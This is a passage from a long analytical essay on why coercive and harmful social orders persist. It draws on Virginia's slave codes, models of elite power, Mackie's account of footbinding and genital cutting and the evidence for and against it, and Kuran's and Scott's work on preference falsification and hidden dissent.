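| Anyone who reported a minister for marrying a white person to a black or mixed-race person | Half of a fine of 10,000 pounds of tobacco |
| A constable who failed to pass on a captured runaway | A fine of 200 pounds of tobacco |
| The poor of the parish | The proceeds from slaves' confiscated animals |
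| The owner of a slave killed under the code | The slave's value, from public funds |

Someone who wanted the tobacco reward did not need a theory about who was a slave by nature. White servants may be the best example of Tilly's point about victims. Masters exploited them too, but the code gave them a right to complain in court and promised that no black or Indian buyer could own their labour. In 1661, the assembly worried about English and African workers running away together. By 1705, the English workers had something to lose by doing so. But the code shows only what the assembly offered, and we don't know how many servants valued it or how many neighbours collected rewards.

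Paired categories also endanger the people who benefit from them. Wright points out that a clear line makes it easier for those below it to recognise one another and organise. Tilly expected adaptation to reduce this danger, because people who have built a bearable routine hesitate to risk it. Keeping a few hogs was presumably such a routine, and when the Virginia assembly confiscated slaves' hogs, it took away something they might have been afraid to lose.

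Tilly's most disputable claim is that mistaken beliefs help sustain an inequality but do little to start it. The early Virginia acts fit this claim, since the legislators wrote about lost labour and uncertain legal status and offered no theory of natural slaves. But in 1662 they doubled the fine for fornication when a Christian committed it with a black partner, and in 1705 they called children of mixed parentage "spurious issue". Contempt was evidently present early, and we cannot tell from the statutes whether it preceded the planters' interest in lifelong labour or grew out of it. Tilly admitted that his examples were illustrations, not strong evidence. He proposed looking for cases where similar organisations arose among people with different beliefs, or where beliefs changed and organisations did not.

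### When the law changes sides

A new law often fails to end an order that depends on law. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) uses an economic model to explain why. It distinguishes de jure power, which political institutions such as voting rights give people, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. An elite that loses de jure power can build up its de facto power, for example by bribing officials, capturing parties or paying armed men.

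In the model, an elite and a much larger group of citizens compete for control in every period. The winners choose between a free and a repressive labour market, and decide whether the next period will be democratic. Suppose that 10 landowners face 1,000 workers who each produce 1, and that repression transfers half of this output to the landowners without reducing the total. Each landowner gains 50 and each worker loses 0.5. A unit of spending on political influence costs a landowner and a worker the same, but the landowner has 100 times as much at stake, so in equilibrium only the landowners spend.

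Democracy gives the citizens an advantage, which Acemoglu and Robinson call η. A landowner keeps spending until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of expected benefit. The prize for winning is the same under both regimes, so landowners stop at the same probability of winning under both, and to reach it in a democracy they have to cancel η completely:

*u*(democracy) = *u*(nondemocracy) + η / (φ*M*)

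Here *u* is each landowner's spending, *M* is the number of landowners and φ is the power that one unit of spending buys. If η is 20, *M* is 10 and φ is 1, each landowner spends 2 more under democracy than without it, and the landowners control the labour market exactly as often. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

This result holds only if money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. If it buys less, the elite makes up only part of its loss. A large enough η can also make the elite give up, because the citizens would win even in their worst year if the elite spent nothing. Democracy can then become permanent, although the outcome may depend on what everyone expects. If η is smaller than that, strengthening democracy may backfire, because an elite that would lose more under a future democracy will spend more now to prevent one.

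Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after slavery ended. Former slaves gained the vote, but planters kept large estates and cheap labour by limiting workers' ability to move, taking away their votes, and using intimidation and lynching. The example illustrates the model without testing it, and other theories could explain the same history. It also only partly supports the idea that force disappears from view. Someone reading only the new constitutional rights would have missed the coercion, but lynchings were harder to overlook than threats that never had to be carried out.

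### Who could see the force

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault described a kind of control that uses little open force, which he called disciplinary power. He argued that barracks, schools, hospitals and factories came to set detailed standards of conduct, such as exactly how a soldier should stand, and rewarded or punished people by how closely they conformed. An officer who corrects every small fault seldom needs to flog anyone. The written pass that Virginia slaves had to carry was a little like this kind of control, since anyone who met them on the road could check it, but the penalty for not having one was 20 lashes.

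Virginia's legislators clearly thought they needed open force. In the 1705 code, they complained that slaves "many times" ran away and hid in swamps and woods. They let anyone kill a runaway who failed to return after a proclamation at church, and let courts order the dismemberment of a runaway caught by searchers, for the purpose of "terrifying others". In 1701, they had offered 1,000 pounds of tobacco to anyone who captured or killed one runaway, named Billy. The 1723 law published by Encyclopedia Virginia as *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes* also mentions "conspiracies and insurrections" in its title. Southern colonies eventually organised regular slave patrols as well. Lawmakers may have exaggerated the danger out of fear, and the statutes don't show how many people ran away. Still, they probably wouldn't have taken these measures if they had believed that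 their slaves accepted slavery.

The force was therefore quite visible to the people who used it and to those who suffered it. Outsiders saw less of it, and planters tried to reassure them. Robert Beverley, in *The History and Present State of Virginia* (1705), wrote that he had heard that people in England thought service in the colony strangely cruel. He replied that servants and slaves did the same work as every common freeman, which may have been true, but unlike them, a freeman could leave that work without a pass.

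The assembly did hide its own choice. In its acts of 1662 and 1667, it had admitted that there were doubts about who was a slave and that somebody had to settle them. The 1705 clause on baptism and children kept the rulings but no longer mentioned the doubts. A child who heard the code at the church door twice a year would have heard it about 40 times by the age of 20. White or black, that child would have learned in detail what happened to runaways, but nothing in the clause on birth suggested that the rule had ever been open to question.

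## How harmful customs hold without anyone wanting them

Some harmful practices have lasted for centuries with little help from the law, unlike slavery in Virginia, where planters needed courts, rewards and patrols to keep people enslaved. These practices last because each family fears being the only one to give them up. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that footbinding in China and female genital cutting in Africa both persisted in this way.

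A Chinese mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between six and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and bandaged it tightly. After some years the foot was a bowed stump about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died. Genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the cutter also closes the wound, leaving only a small opening for urine and menstrual blood. Women passed on both practices, and even families who opposed them took part. The usual explanation was that a girl could not marry properly otherwise.

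### Why one family cannot leave alone

A self-enforcing convention is a practice each person follows because others do, so no one gains by being the only one to stop. Suppose parents value a daughter's marriage at 10, and binding her feet does harm they value at 4 in pain and danger. A bound daughter always marries, so binding yields 6. An unbound daughter marries only if she meets a family that will accept her, so her chance of marrying equals the share of families that would. If 30% would, not binding yields 3 on average. Not binding is better only when the share passes 60%. Every family would get 10 if all of them stopped, but the first to stop gets nothing because no other family will yet accept its daughter.

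Even if all the parents in this example think binding cruel, they will still do it. Mackie compares them to drivers. A religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the order within two weeks because of the accidents.

His solution is for many families to stop binding at once. Members of the Chinese anti-footbinding societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gives unbound daughters men they can marry, and it also makes binding less worthwhile. Suppose 30% of families make both promises and the rest accept only bound brides. A bound daughter now has a 70% chance of marrying, so binding yields 7 − 4 = 3, the same as not binding. If any more families join, not binding becomes the better choice. The promise about sons has halved the share of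 families needed, from 60% to 30%.

A pledge can also start among far fewer people if they mostly marry one another, and members of church fellowships made the first Chinese pledges. Education helps by changing how harmful parents think binding is. If they come to rate the harm at 7 instead of 4, families are better off abandoning binding once more than 30% of families would accept an unbound bride, even without the promise about sons. But if only 20% would accept one, all families keep binding. A campaign could change nearly everyone's mind before it changed anyone's behaviour, so Mackie advised reformers to measure their progress by attitudes.

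### From the palace to the village

Mackie thinks these conventions began in coercion. An emperor who kept several thousand women wanted to prevent them from meeting other men, and crippling them was one way. Families just below the court copied the practice so that their daughters could marry into the court, and the families below them did the same. He compares this to a theatre in which the tallest people take the front row and stand up, so everyone behind has to stand too. The tall people eventually leave, but nobody sits down. His evidence for this origin is thin. The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem about a dancer, and he is only guessing that slave traders invented the practice to stop girls running away. His explanation of why it lasted does not depend on that guess.

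Over time people may also become unaware of the alternative. Mackie uses the term "belief trap" for a belief that seems too risky to test. He reports that some Bambara people in Mali believed a man would die if he touched a clitoris during intercourse, a belief few men would want to test. Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation told the researcher Hanny Lightfoot-Klein that their urination was normal. When she asked how long it took, the answer was "Normal-about 15 minutes." Girls in their community underwent the operation before puberty, so the women had nobody to compare themselves with.

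### What happened after the pledges

China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding with severe penalties in 1665 and failed. An edict in 1847 also failed. In 1874, missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society, borrowing the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. A Chinese-led society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. The last figure must refer to girls growing up at the time, since many older women's feet could never have recovered, but the practice still collapsed within a generation.

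Mackie doubts that modernisation in general explains this. In one later survey, parents had arranged 54% of the urban marriages made between 1900 and 1938, so family life was changing much more slowly than footbinding. A missionary had written in 1865 that only poverty kept footbinding from becoming universal. But the societies' most successful years were also years of revolution, new factories and, in 1912, a national ban, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the societies' effect from these other causes.

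His best evidence that people feel trapped comes from a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 70 women and 40 men. Among the women, 60% wanted to abolish genital cutting and 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26% held both positions. The survey's author wrote, "No one dares to be the first to abandon it." However, the students were few and unusually well educated.

In Senegal, where the organisation Tostan had been running education programmes, the village of Malicounda devised its own pledge and publicly gave up cutting. Mackie wrote in a later chapter that he heard about it in the summer of 1998, that the pledge had worked "unequivocally", and that nearby villages were devising others. The reformers had not read his article, so the episode is a fair test of his prediction that pledges would help. But a declaration does not prove that cutting has stopped. Nafissatou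 Diop and Ian Askew (2009) compared 20 villages that took part in the programme with similar villages that did not. Reported cutting of girls aged ten and under fell only in the villages that took part. The study relied on parents' reports, however, and parents who have just attended a programme against cutting have a reason to deny having their daughters cut.

### Girls who sat and spun

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates conclude from interviews with about 1,800 elderly village women that footbinding had a different purpose, which was to keep young girls sitting still at useful work. CNN (2017) reported that girls began spinning yarn at six or seven, around the age of binding, and that footbinding lasted longest where homemade cloth still paid. One woman said that her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, telling her that nobody would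 want her otherwise, then walked her home and sat her down to spin. Other people also brought the girl their cotton and paid her in money or steamed bread to spin it. If Bossen and Gates are right, some people did want the custom, because households lived partly on what girls made.

In *Economic correlates of footbinding*, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) tested this using interviews with nearly 7,700 women from 12 inland provinces. The odds of having had bound feet were about 1.6 times as high for women who had done handwork for sale as girls. That result was robust in Sichuan, but in the other provinces it fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for clustering in the sample. Having a mother with bound feet raised the odds about sixfold. Having heard of a ban as a girl made no difference. In a subsample of 137, bound girls spun as much cotton a day as unbound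 ones. So binding evidently did not stop girls from spinning, contrary to what many writers had assumed, but there is no sign that it made them spin faster.

Evidence about marriages fits Mackie's account less well. Gates, Bossen and Melissa Brown pooled their interviews with 7,314 rural women for *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012). Women often repeated the saying "no footbinding, no marriage", but 99% of those interviewed had married, and of those married by 1949 only 66% had ever had their feet bound. Since there were more men than women, almost any woman could find a husband. In most regions, with Sichuan the main exception, women with bound feet were also no more likely to marry into a wealthier household, even in age groups where most girls had been bound.

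A weaver from Hubei, whom the article calls Ms. Wang, had bound feet and was probably her family's main source of cash. One grain bag of her weaving sold for enough to buy ten days' rice for eight people. Her family did not marry her off until she was 24, and then to a much poorer man. She still resented this at 83.

These figures do not rule out a convention, because parents act on what they believe about the marriage market. But unlike the Bambara, these parents were not trapped in their belief, because they could test it in any village where some wives had unbound feet. Some girls also did not accept what their mothers told them. In Sichuan, 44% of the women whose feet had been bound said they had resisted, and 20% said they had agreed. One girl resisted from age six until she was fifteen, when her mother gave up.

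Gates had also sent Mackie early results, in which village women almost never recalled any campaign against footbinding. He replied in a footnote that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the elites whom villagers copied, and that her findings mostly complemented his. The earlier example supports his second point. If a bound girl's spinning brings in 3, binding yields 9 instead of 6, and abandoning it is better only when more than 90% of families accept unbound brides. Once factory thread eliminates those earnings, the threshold falls back to 60%. Cheap cloth could therefore weaken a convention that a pledge, or a few defiant daughters, then ended.

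Some economists also combine the two motives, but they treat binding as a hindrance to work. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) connects the rise of footbinding to the civil service examinations, which opened high office to talented men from lesser families and unsettled the marriage market. An earlier version of the argument, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some economics of foot binding* (2019), is that footbinding declined because it gave less advantage in marriage after the state abolished the examinations in 1905, and because there was better-paid work for women who could walk. That may hold for towns with factories, but Bossen and Gates have better evidence for villages where girls spun at home.

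### A test in Sudan

By the 2010s, development agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programmes against genital cutting that treated it as a social convention. In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in the Sudanese state of Gezira. In their model, two families can arrange a marriage only if both cut or neither does. With a payoff of 10 for marriage and a loss of 4 for cutting, everyone ends up cutting if more than 70% of families start out doing so, and otherwise nobody does. If cutting works this way, rates in real communities should be close to 0 or 100%.

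Surveys about cutting are unreliable because people know what the interviewer hopes to hear, so Efferson and colleagues used a local custom instead. Families in Gezira usually have a girl cut by the summer before she starts school and put henna on her feet, which they do at no other time in her childhood. Traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering school in 45 communities, and doctors asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been "purified".

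One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating cutting communities from the rest. A community might contain two circles of families, each marrying only within itself, so the researchers also tested attitudes. They measured how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words. Two circles with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one, centred near zero. Families who cut their daughters apparently lived among families who didn't.

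One possible reply is that the convention was already collapsing when the researchers studied it, since Mackie had put the rate of cutting at 99% of women in the parts of Sudan that practised it. But he also expected such a collapse to be quick, so it would be odd to find 44 communities partway through it in the same summer.

The assumption that every family sees the same costs is a more promising one to question. Suppose half the families value cutting itself at 2, perhaps because they think their religion requires it, and the other half think it costs 7. Each child then has a 50% chance of a suitable match. The first half get 5 + 2 = 7 by cutting and 5 by stopping, so they continue. The second half get 5 by not cutting and would get 5 - 7 = -2 by cutting, so they don't start. The mixture is stable, although every family still cares about finding a match. On this reading, the Sudanese results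 are evidence against the idea that whole communities are trapped in a practice nobody wants. Some families may still be trapped, and Efferson and colleagues say explicitly that marriage prospects may matter to some.

By the same numbers, a public declaration would change nothing if only the second half turned up to make it, because they have already stopped. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, gave this warning in a University of Zurich statement. The first half would not give up the custom until they saw more than 60% of families refusing it. Charles Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that the study had not tested any programme, so it cannot show that pledges fail.

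The pressure to be cut may also come from outside marriage. In a message published in Darwinian Conservatism's *Gerry Mackie's Response* (2009), Mackie called Sierra Leone an outlier to his account, because cutting there is central to women's secret societies. One woman he mentions chose it as an adult, partly because her family and her group treated her as a child while she was uncut. She too was doing what others expected, but she needed acceptance from her family and group rather than from suitors.

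### Punishing people who don't punish

In the marriage example, a family that stops binding finds no husband for its daughter, but nobody punishes the family. Punishment can support a much wider range of customs, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992).

Suppose following a rule leaves each person 4 points worse off and does nobody any good, but breaking it brings a penalty of 6 points. People will follow the rule if they expect the penalty. Punishing takes effort, however, and each person would rather leave it to others. Boyd and Richerson's solution is for people to punish those who fail to punish as well. If punishing an offender loses someone 1 point and being caught letting one off loses them 6, everyone joins in. Once they all do, offenders are rare and maintaining the threat takes almost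 no effort. The argument doesn't depend on what the rule requires, so it applies to useless or cruel rules as well as good ones. It shows that such a rule can last but doesn't explain how it starts. Virginia's assembly wrote a penalty for failing to enforce a rule into law when it fined constables who failed to pass on a captured runaway.

In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy offered an explanation for why people would enforce a rule they dislike when nobody makes them. Someone who obeys out of fear may worry that others can tell, and so criticise offenders to look sincere. Their computer model placed a few true believers among a large majority who privately rejected a norm. A small cluster of believers could set off a wave of compliance and enforcement across the whole population when people could see only their neighbours. If everyone could see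 everyone, the wave usually failed to start because the believers were too obviously outnumbered.

Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy then looked for this behaviour in the laboratory, in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). They held a wine tasting and, in a second experiment, asked people to judge an academic text. Participants who had gone along with the group under pressure went on to criticise the one person who disagreed with it. In a third experiment, observers took people who enforced a norm to be genuine supporters of it, so enforcing a norm does help people hide their doubts about it. A dissenter surrounded by such people would conclude that the norm is popular, and might begin enforcing it too. The stakes in judging wine are low, though, and these experiments don't show how often a mother who bound her daughter's feet was hiding doubts of her own.

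### Unequal bargains between arbitrary groups

Everyone in the marriage example would be better off if everyone stopped, but in many coercive orders one side gains. Convention can hold these orders in place too. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young modelled this in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). In their model, pairs of people divide a sum of 100. Each demands 30, 50 or 70, and if the two demands add up to more than 100, neither gets anything. People remember what earlier partners demanded and usually make the demand that would have earned the most against them.

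In another version of the game, each player has a colour, blue or green, that has no bearing on the rules. By chance, several greens may meet blues who demand 70. These greens learn to ask blues for 30, and blues learn that demanding 70 works. A green who asks for 30 is sure to get it, so asking for 50 yields more on average only if more than 60% of blues would settle for half. The footbinding example has the same threshold for the same reason. Axtell, Epstein and Young found that equal division is the most likely state in the very long run, but that an unequal one can last an extremely long time before chance upsets it.

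Blues would give way once about 29% of greens insisted on half, which may be sooner than greens expect. A blue who demands 70 gets it only from greens who ask for 30, while a blue who demands 50 gets it from both kinds of green, so above that share blues do better on average by demanding 50. Until then, each green who insists on half gets nothing. Greens therefore have the same problem as parents who want to stop binding, and a pledge would help them in the same way.

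The philosopher Cailin O'Connor took these models further in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She argues that categories such as gender first become useful for dividing up tasks, and that unequal shares emerge easily once people treat one another differently by category. A minority is often at a disadvantage just because it is small. If greens are 10% of the population and people meet at random, nine in ten of a green's partners are blue, but only one in ten of a blue's partners is green. Greens therefore learn how to deal with blues much faster than blues learn how to deal with greens, and often settle for 30 before blues have a reason to ask for less than 70. A group with more to fall back on when bargaining fails also tends to get the larger share.

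Unlike Virginia's planters, nobody in these models is prejudiced or uses force. The models therefore describe Virginia poorly, but they show that an unequal division could outlast the prejudice and force that started it. A green born into the arrangement would see every other green ask for 30 and get it, and would have to risk that 30 to find out whether a blue would accept half.

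## How silence in public turns into ignorance in private

A Somali student who opposed genital cutting but had it done to her daughter would have looked to her neighbours like a supporter of the custom. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when social pressure leads people to state in public a preference they do not hold in private. He argues that it hides opponents of an order from one another. Over generations, opposition can also disappear, because children learn from what their elders say aloud.

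### Why people misstate what they want

The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago*, although its members widely admired both him and the novel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells this example in his New Republic review of Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran thinks the state never had the resources to compel such behaviour by terror alone. Much of the pressure came from the other people in the room, many of whom were pretending too.

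Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models the choice as a trade-off between reputation and integrity. He leaves out the person's hope for a better government, because one voice among millions hardly affects who governs. Let *x* be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people he expects to side with it publicly. His two options are then worth:

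*V*(opposition) = *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

*V*(government) = *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* and *f* are the rewards for siding with each camp, and they grow with its size. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to his private one. In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets, and the person joins the opposition once *S* reaches 1 − *x*. Someone with an *x* of 0.8 joins when 20% of people have come out against the government, while someone with an *x* of 0.3 joins when 70% have.

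The sociologist Granovetter called this tipping point a person's threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It depends on what others appear to think, so everyone who feigns support for the government gives others a reason to do the same.

### A revolt among ten people

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, the first protests whatever anyone else does, which brings public opposition to 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there.

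Suppose an official treats the second person badly, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the first protester, bringing opposition to 20%. That is enough to bring in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until 90% are protesting and only the tenth person holds out. In the simple version of the model above, average private opposition has risen only from 53% to 54%.

In a slightly different population, where the third person's threshold was 30, the same incident would have raised opposition only to 20%. Nobody could have told the two populations apart beforehand, because each had one protester and nine apparent supporters of the government.

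This may be why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. Kuran recounts that a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told his associates that the Shah would survive. But surprise alone does not show that people had been hiding their views, because observers would also have been surprised if many Iranians had been content and then quickly changed their minds.

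What people say afterwards is not much help either. The New Republic reported that a year after the Hungarian revolution of 1989, a Hungarian remarked, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Some former communists were presumably hiding their past support.

### What the children hear

The model in *Sparks and prairie fires* treats private preferences as fixed. In his 1995 book, Kuran adds two ways they can change. One happens within a person's lifetime. Holding an opinion that everyone else seems to find stupid or offensive is uncomfortable, and some people relieve the discomfort by giving the opinion up.

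Public silence can also turn into private ignorance over a generation. People who want to hide an opinion convincingly have to give reasons for the opinion they pretend to hold and keep quiet about facts that count against it. Their children hear these reasons without knowing that the speakers doubt them. An idea that the parents found "unthinkable", meaning disgraceful to express, can then become "unthought" among the children. Children who never hear anyone suggest that girls should be educated like boys, for example, may never consider the idea.

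Extending Kuran's ten-person example can illustrate this step, though the extension is not his. Suppose each person has one child, and the children form their views entirely from pre-revolt public speech, nine-tenths of which favours the government. Each child's private opposition is then 10%, which gives a threshold of 90. The same mistreatment by an official lowers one child's threshold to 80, but no revolt follows.

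| | Thresholds (%) | Average private opposition | Public opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 53% | 10% |
| Parents after the incident | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 54% | 90% |
| Children | 90 for all ten | 10% | 0% |
| Children after the incident | 80 for one, 90 for nine | 11% | 0% |

Real children also learn from what happens to them. Suppose they live through the same things as their parents and give that experience the same weight as public speech. Their average private opposition is about 32%, and the lowest threshold is 45, so nobody replaces the lone protester. The grandchildren hear no opposition, but if their experience is still the same, their average private opposition is about 27%. In this version discontent never disappears, although nobody expresses it.

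Kuran accepts that experience limits the effect. He expects ideas to vanish most completely where people depend on others for their knowledge, where no dissenters are left, and where little news arrives from outside. A child turned away from the village well can find it humiliating without hearing a public debate, but she might need one to learn that anyone can draw water in other places.

Eastern Europe offers some evidence for this distinction between having a grievance and having an alternative in mind. Many dissidents who despised their governments, and said so at great risk, kept believing in some form of socialism into the 1980s. The Hungarian economist János Kornai later described the early reformers, himself included, as naive about what reform could achieve. Kuran attributes such beliefs partly to decades of distorted public discussion. But some of these people may simply have found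 socialism convincing, and others may not have said everything they thought.

Sunstein objects in The New Republic that Kuran treats private preferences as genuine and public ones as false, even though private views also come from other people. A racist may have absorbed his opinions from his family, and what shame makes him say in public may be closer to what he believes on reflection. The illustration supports this objection, because the children sincerely favour the government as a result of their parents' lies.

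### Caste, Kuran's own case

Castes are ranked groups that people join by birth and usually marry within. Hindu society placed the people it called untouchables, many of whom now call themselves Dalits, below the rest. Kuran wanted to know why they had not overthrown a system that he thought had lasted so long with little use of force. His claim about force is open to doubt, since landowners often beat people who broke caste rules.

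In 1976, the economist George Akerlof had already explained part of why people obeyed caste rules. Anyone who hired a person for work reserved for a higher caste lost customers, and people who dealt with an outcaste risked becoming outcastes themselves, so no one could safely break away on their own. Kuran added that castes also punished people for criticising the rules, which kept potential rebels from finding one another. According to The New Republic, a group might have founded a colony without caste, but each potential member waited for the others to commit. Low castes also ostracised their own nonconformists, which helped maintain the system that degraded them.

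Besides describing how people conceal their beliefs, Kuran cites evidence that Hindu ideology "has contributed to the untouchables' acceptance of their deprivations as fair". According to the doctrine of karma, people's conduct in earlier lives determines the rank they are born into, and those who perform their duties without complaint can hope to be reborn higher.

Geneticists have estimated how long people in India have been marrying within caste. When two populations mix, their descendants carry long stretches of DNA from each. These stretches get shorter with every generation, so their length shows roughly when the mixing took place. Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*, dated the mixing in India to between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. They found it in nearly every group they studied, including groups that later married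 almost entirely among themselves. Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016), in *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India*, found that several upper-caste populations stopped mixing and began marrying within the group about 70 generations ago. That was about 1,600 or 2,000 years ago, depending on whether a generation is taken to be 22.5 or 29 years.

These dates make it unlikely that British rule created the marriage rule, though it may have changed other parts of the system. They also show that the rule had a beginning, which later generations could easily have forgotten. But we can infer from DNA only whom people had children with, not whether they thought the rule was right.

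We need their words for that, and some of them rejected caste openly. Ravidas, a poet of the fifteenth or sixteenth century from a caste of leather workers, sang of a city without sorrow, where there are no taxes and nobody ranks second or third. In 1873 the reformer Jotirao Phule published *Gulamgiri* ("Slavery"), which compared the position of the low castes with that of American slaves. B. R. Ambedkar, born an untouchable, led a public burning of the Hindu law book *Manusmriti* in 1927, and in 1956 he converted to Buddhism with several hundred thousand followers.

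Kuran can explain Phule and Ambedkar, since he thinks European ideas of equality reopened the question in the nineteenth century. Ravidas is harder for him to explain, because some untouchables had evidently thought of equality of rank long before British rule. But Ravidas's verses survive partly because the Sikhs included them in their scripture, and we cannot tell how many of his neighbours shared his vision.

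The anthropologist Gerald Berreman found evidence of private rejection partly by accident. While he was studying a village in the Himalayan foothills in the late 1950s, his Brahmin interpreter fell ill and a Muslim schoolteacher took over. *Behind Many Masks* (1962) describes how low-caste villagers then began to speak much more freely. He found that they resented their position and did not think they deserved it. This is what we would expect if they had been concealing their views, although one village and one change of interpreter are a small test. Berreman had also been there longer by then, so the villagers may have come to trust him whoever was interpreting.

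Michael Moffatt reached a different conclusion in *An Untouchable Community in South India* (1979). Higher castes denied their services to the untouchables he studied in Tamil Nadu, who had recreated those services among themselves. They had their own priests, and looked down on groups ranked still lower. Moffatt took this as a sign that they shared the values of the caste system. But someone may value having others beneath him without believing that he belongs beneath anyone else. Ambedkar called such a ranking "graded inequality", and thought it kept the lower castes from uniting.

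### Scott's hidden transcripts

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that scholars often mistake subordinates' public performance for belief. He used the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinates say about power when the powerful cannot hear them. What slaves said in their quarters and servants said in the kitchen differed greatly from what they said to a master's face.

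Scott distinguishes two claims about how domination affects people's minds, which he calls thick and thin false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinates actively believe in the values that justify their position. In the thin version, they are only resigned to the order because they have come to see it as natural and inevitable.

Scott thinks that thick false consciousness, in which subordinates believe their subordination is justified, requires unusual conditions. They may accept an order if they can expect to rise within it, as young men do in a society ruled by elders. They may also accept it if their rulers isolate and watch them so closely that they can never talk among themselves. Most slaves, serfs and untouchables met neither condition. Scott points to evidence that untouchables were less likely than Brahmins to explain their position by karma, and more likely to blame poverty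 or some ancient injustice.

He rejects the thin version too. A serf who has never heard of a society without lords can still imagine the lords working for the serfs, or a world without lords. Popular prints across Europe showed the world turned upside down, with mice hunting cats. Religious movements promised the poor a day when God would humble the rich.

This is good evidence that people could imagine a reversal, but weaker evidence that they weren't resigned, because someone can enjoy a picture of mice hunting cats without expecting a real reversal. The Greeks Williams describes could imagine being enslaved themselves and were still resigned to slavery.

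Folklore is hard to interpret for the same reason. Enslaved people in the American South told stories in which Brer Rabbit outwits stronger animals. The stories might express a wish for revenge, give practical advice about dealing with masters, or just be funny. Joel Chandler Harris, a white journalist, published the best-known collection after emancipation, so we do not know what his informants chose to leave out.

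Robert Deliège examined more direct evidence in *The Myths of Origin of the Indian Untouchables* (1993). In a common type of story, an Untouchable group's ancestor was the brother of a Brahmin and lost his rank through a trick or a misunderstanding, often involving a dead cow. People who tell this story clearly do not think they earned their low status in a past life. But Deliège notes that they are disputing only their own group's place in the ranking, not the ranking itself. The story is therefore evidence against thick false consciousness about their own position, but it is compatible with acceptance of caste in general.

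Public loyalty can also lead scholars to see dissent where there was belief. Russian peasants who refused to obey their landlords often claimed that the tsar had secretly taken their side. Perhaps they believed it, but it was also the safest thing for a rebel to say if soldiers caught him, and Scott emphasises how useful the claim was. Once scholars can read loyal words as a disguise, though, almost any statement is compatible with hidden dissent, and believers become very difficult to identify. A person who really accepted his position would say the same thing in private as in public, so nobody would have reason to record his private words as a hidden transcript.

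Kuran and Scott agree that the first generation conceals its objections, but they differ on what the children hear. If the ten parents in the illustration tell their children at home what they really think, and the children believe them, the thresholds stay as they were and a small incident can still set off a revolt. The untouchables' separate hamlets gave them somewhere to talk, so Scott's account seems likelier there than Kuran's. In *The Whisperers* (2007), by contrast, the historian Orlando Figes describes parents in Stalin's Soviet Union who hid their family's past and their own opinions from their children, for fear that the children would repeat them at school. Which account fits a given society would depend largely on how safely parents could speak to their children.

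### Measuring what people conceal

In a later essay, Sunstein quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition under Hitler and replied, "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?" Some governments have tried to find out, including that of Communist Czechoslovakia, which polled its citizens and kept the results secret. Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* that each issue of the bulletin containing the results carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

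Researchers now often use a list experiment to measure opinions that people might hide from an interviewer. Half the respondents see a list of, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one.

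Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, used this method in Russia in early 2015. They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, less than 10 percentage points below the figure from direct questions. They also tested lists of statements that nobody had reason to lie about, and found signs that people undercount when a list gets longer. Part of the small gap may therefore have come from this undercounting. When they repeated the study in 2020 and 2021, the gap was larger, but they could not rule out the same explanation.

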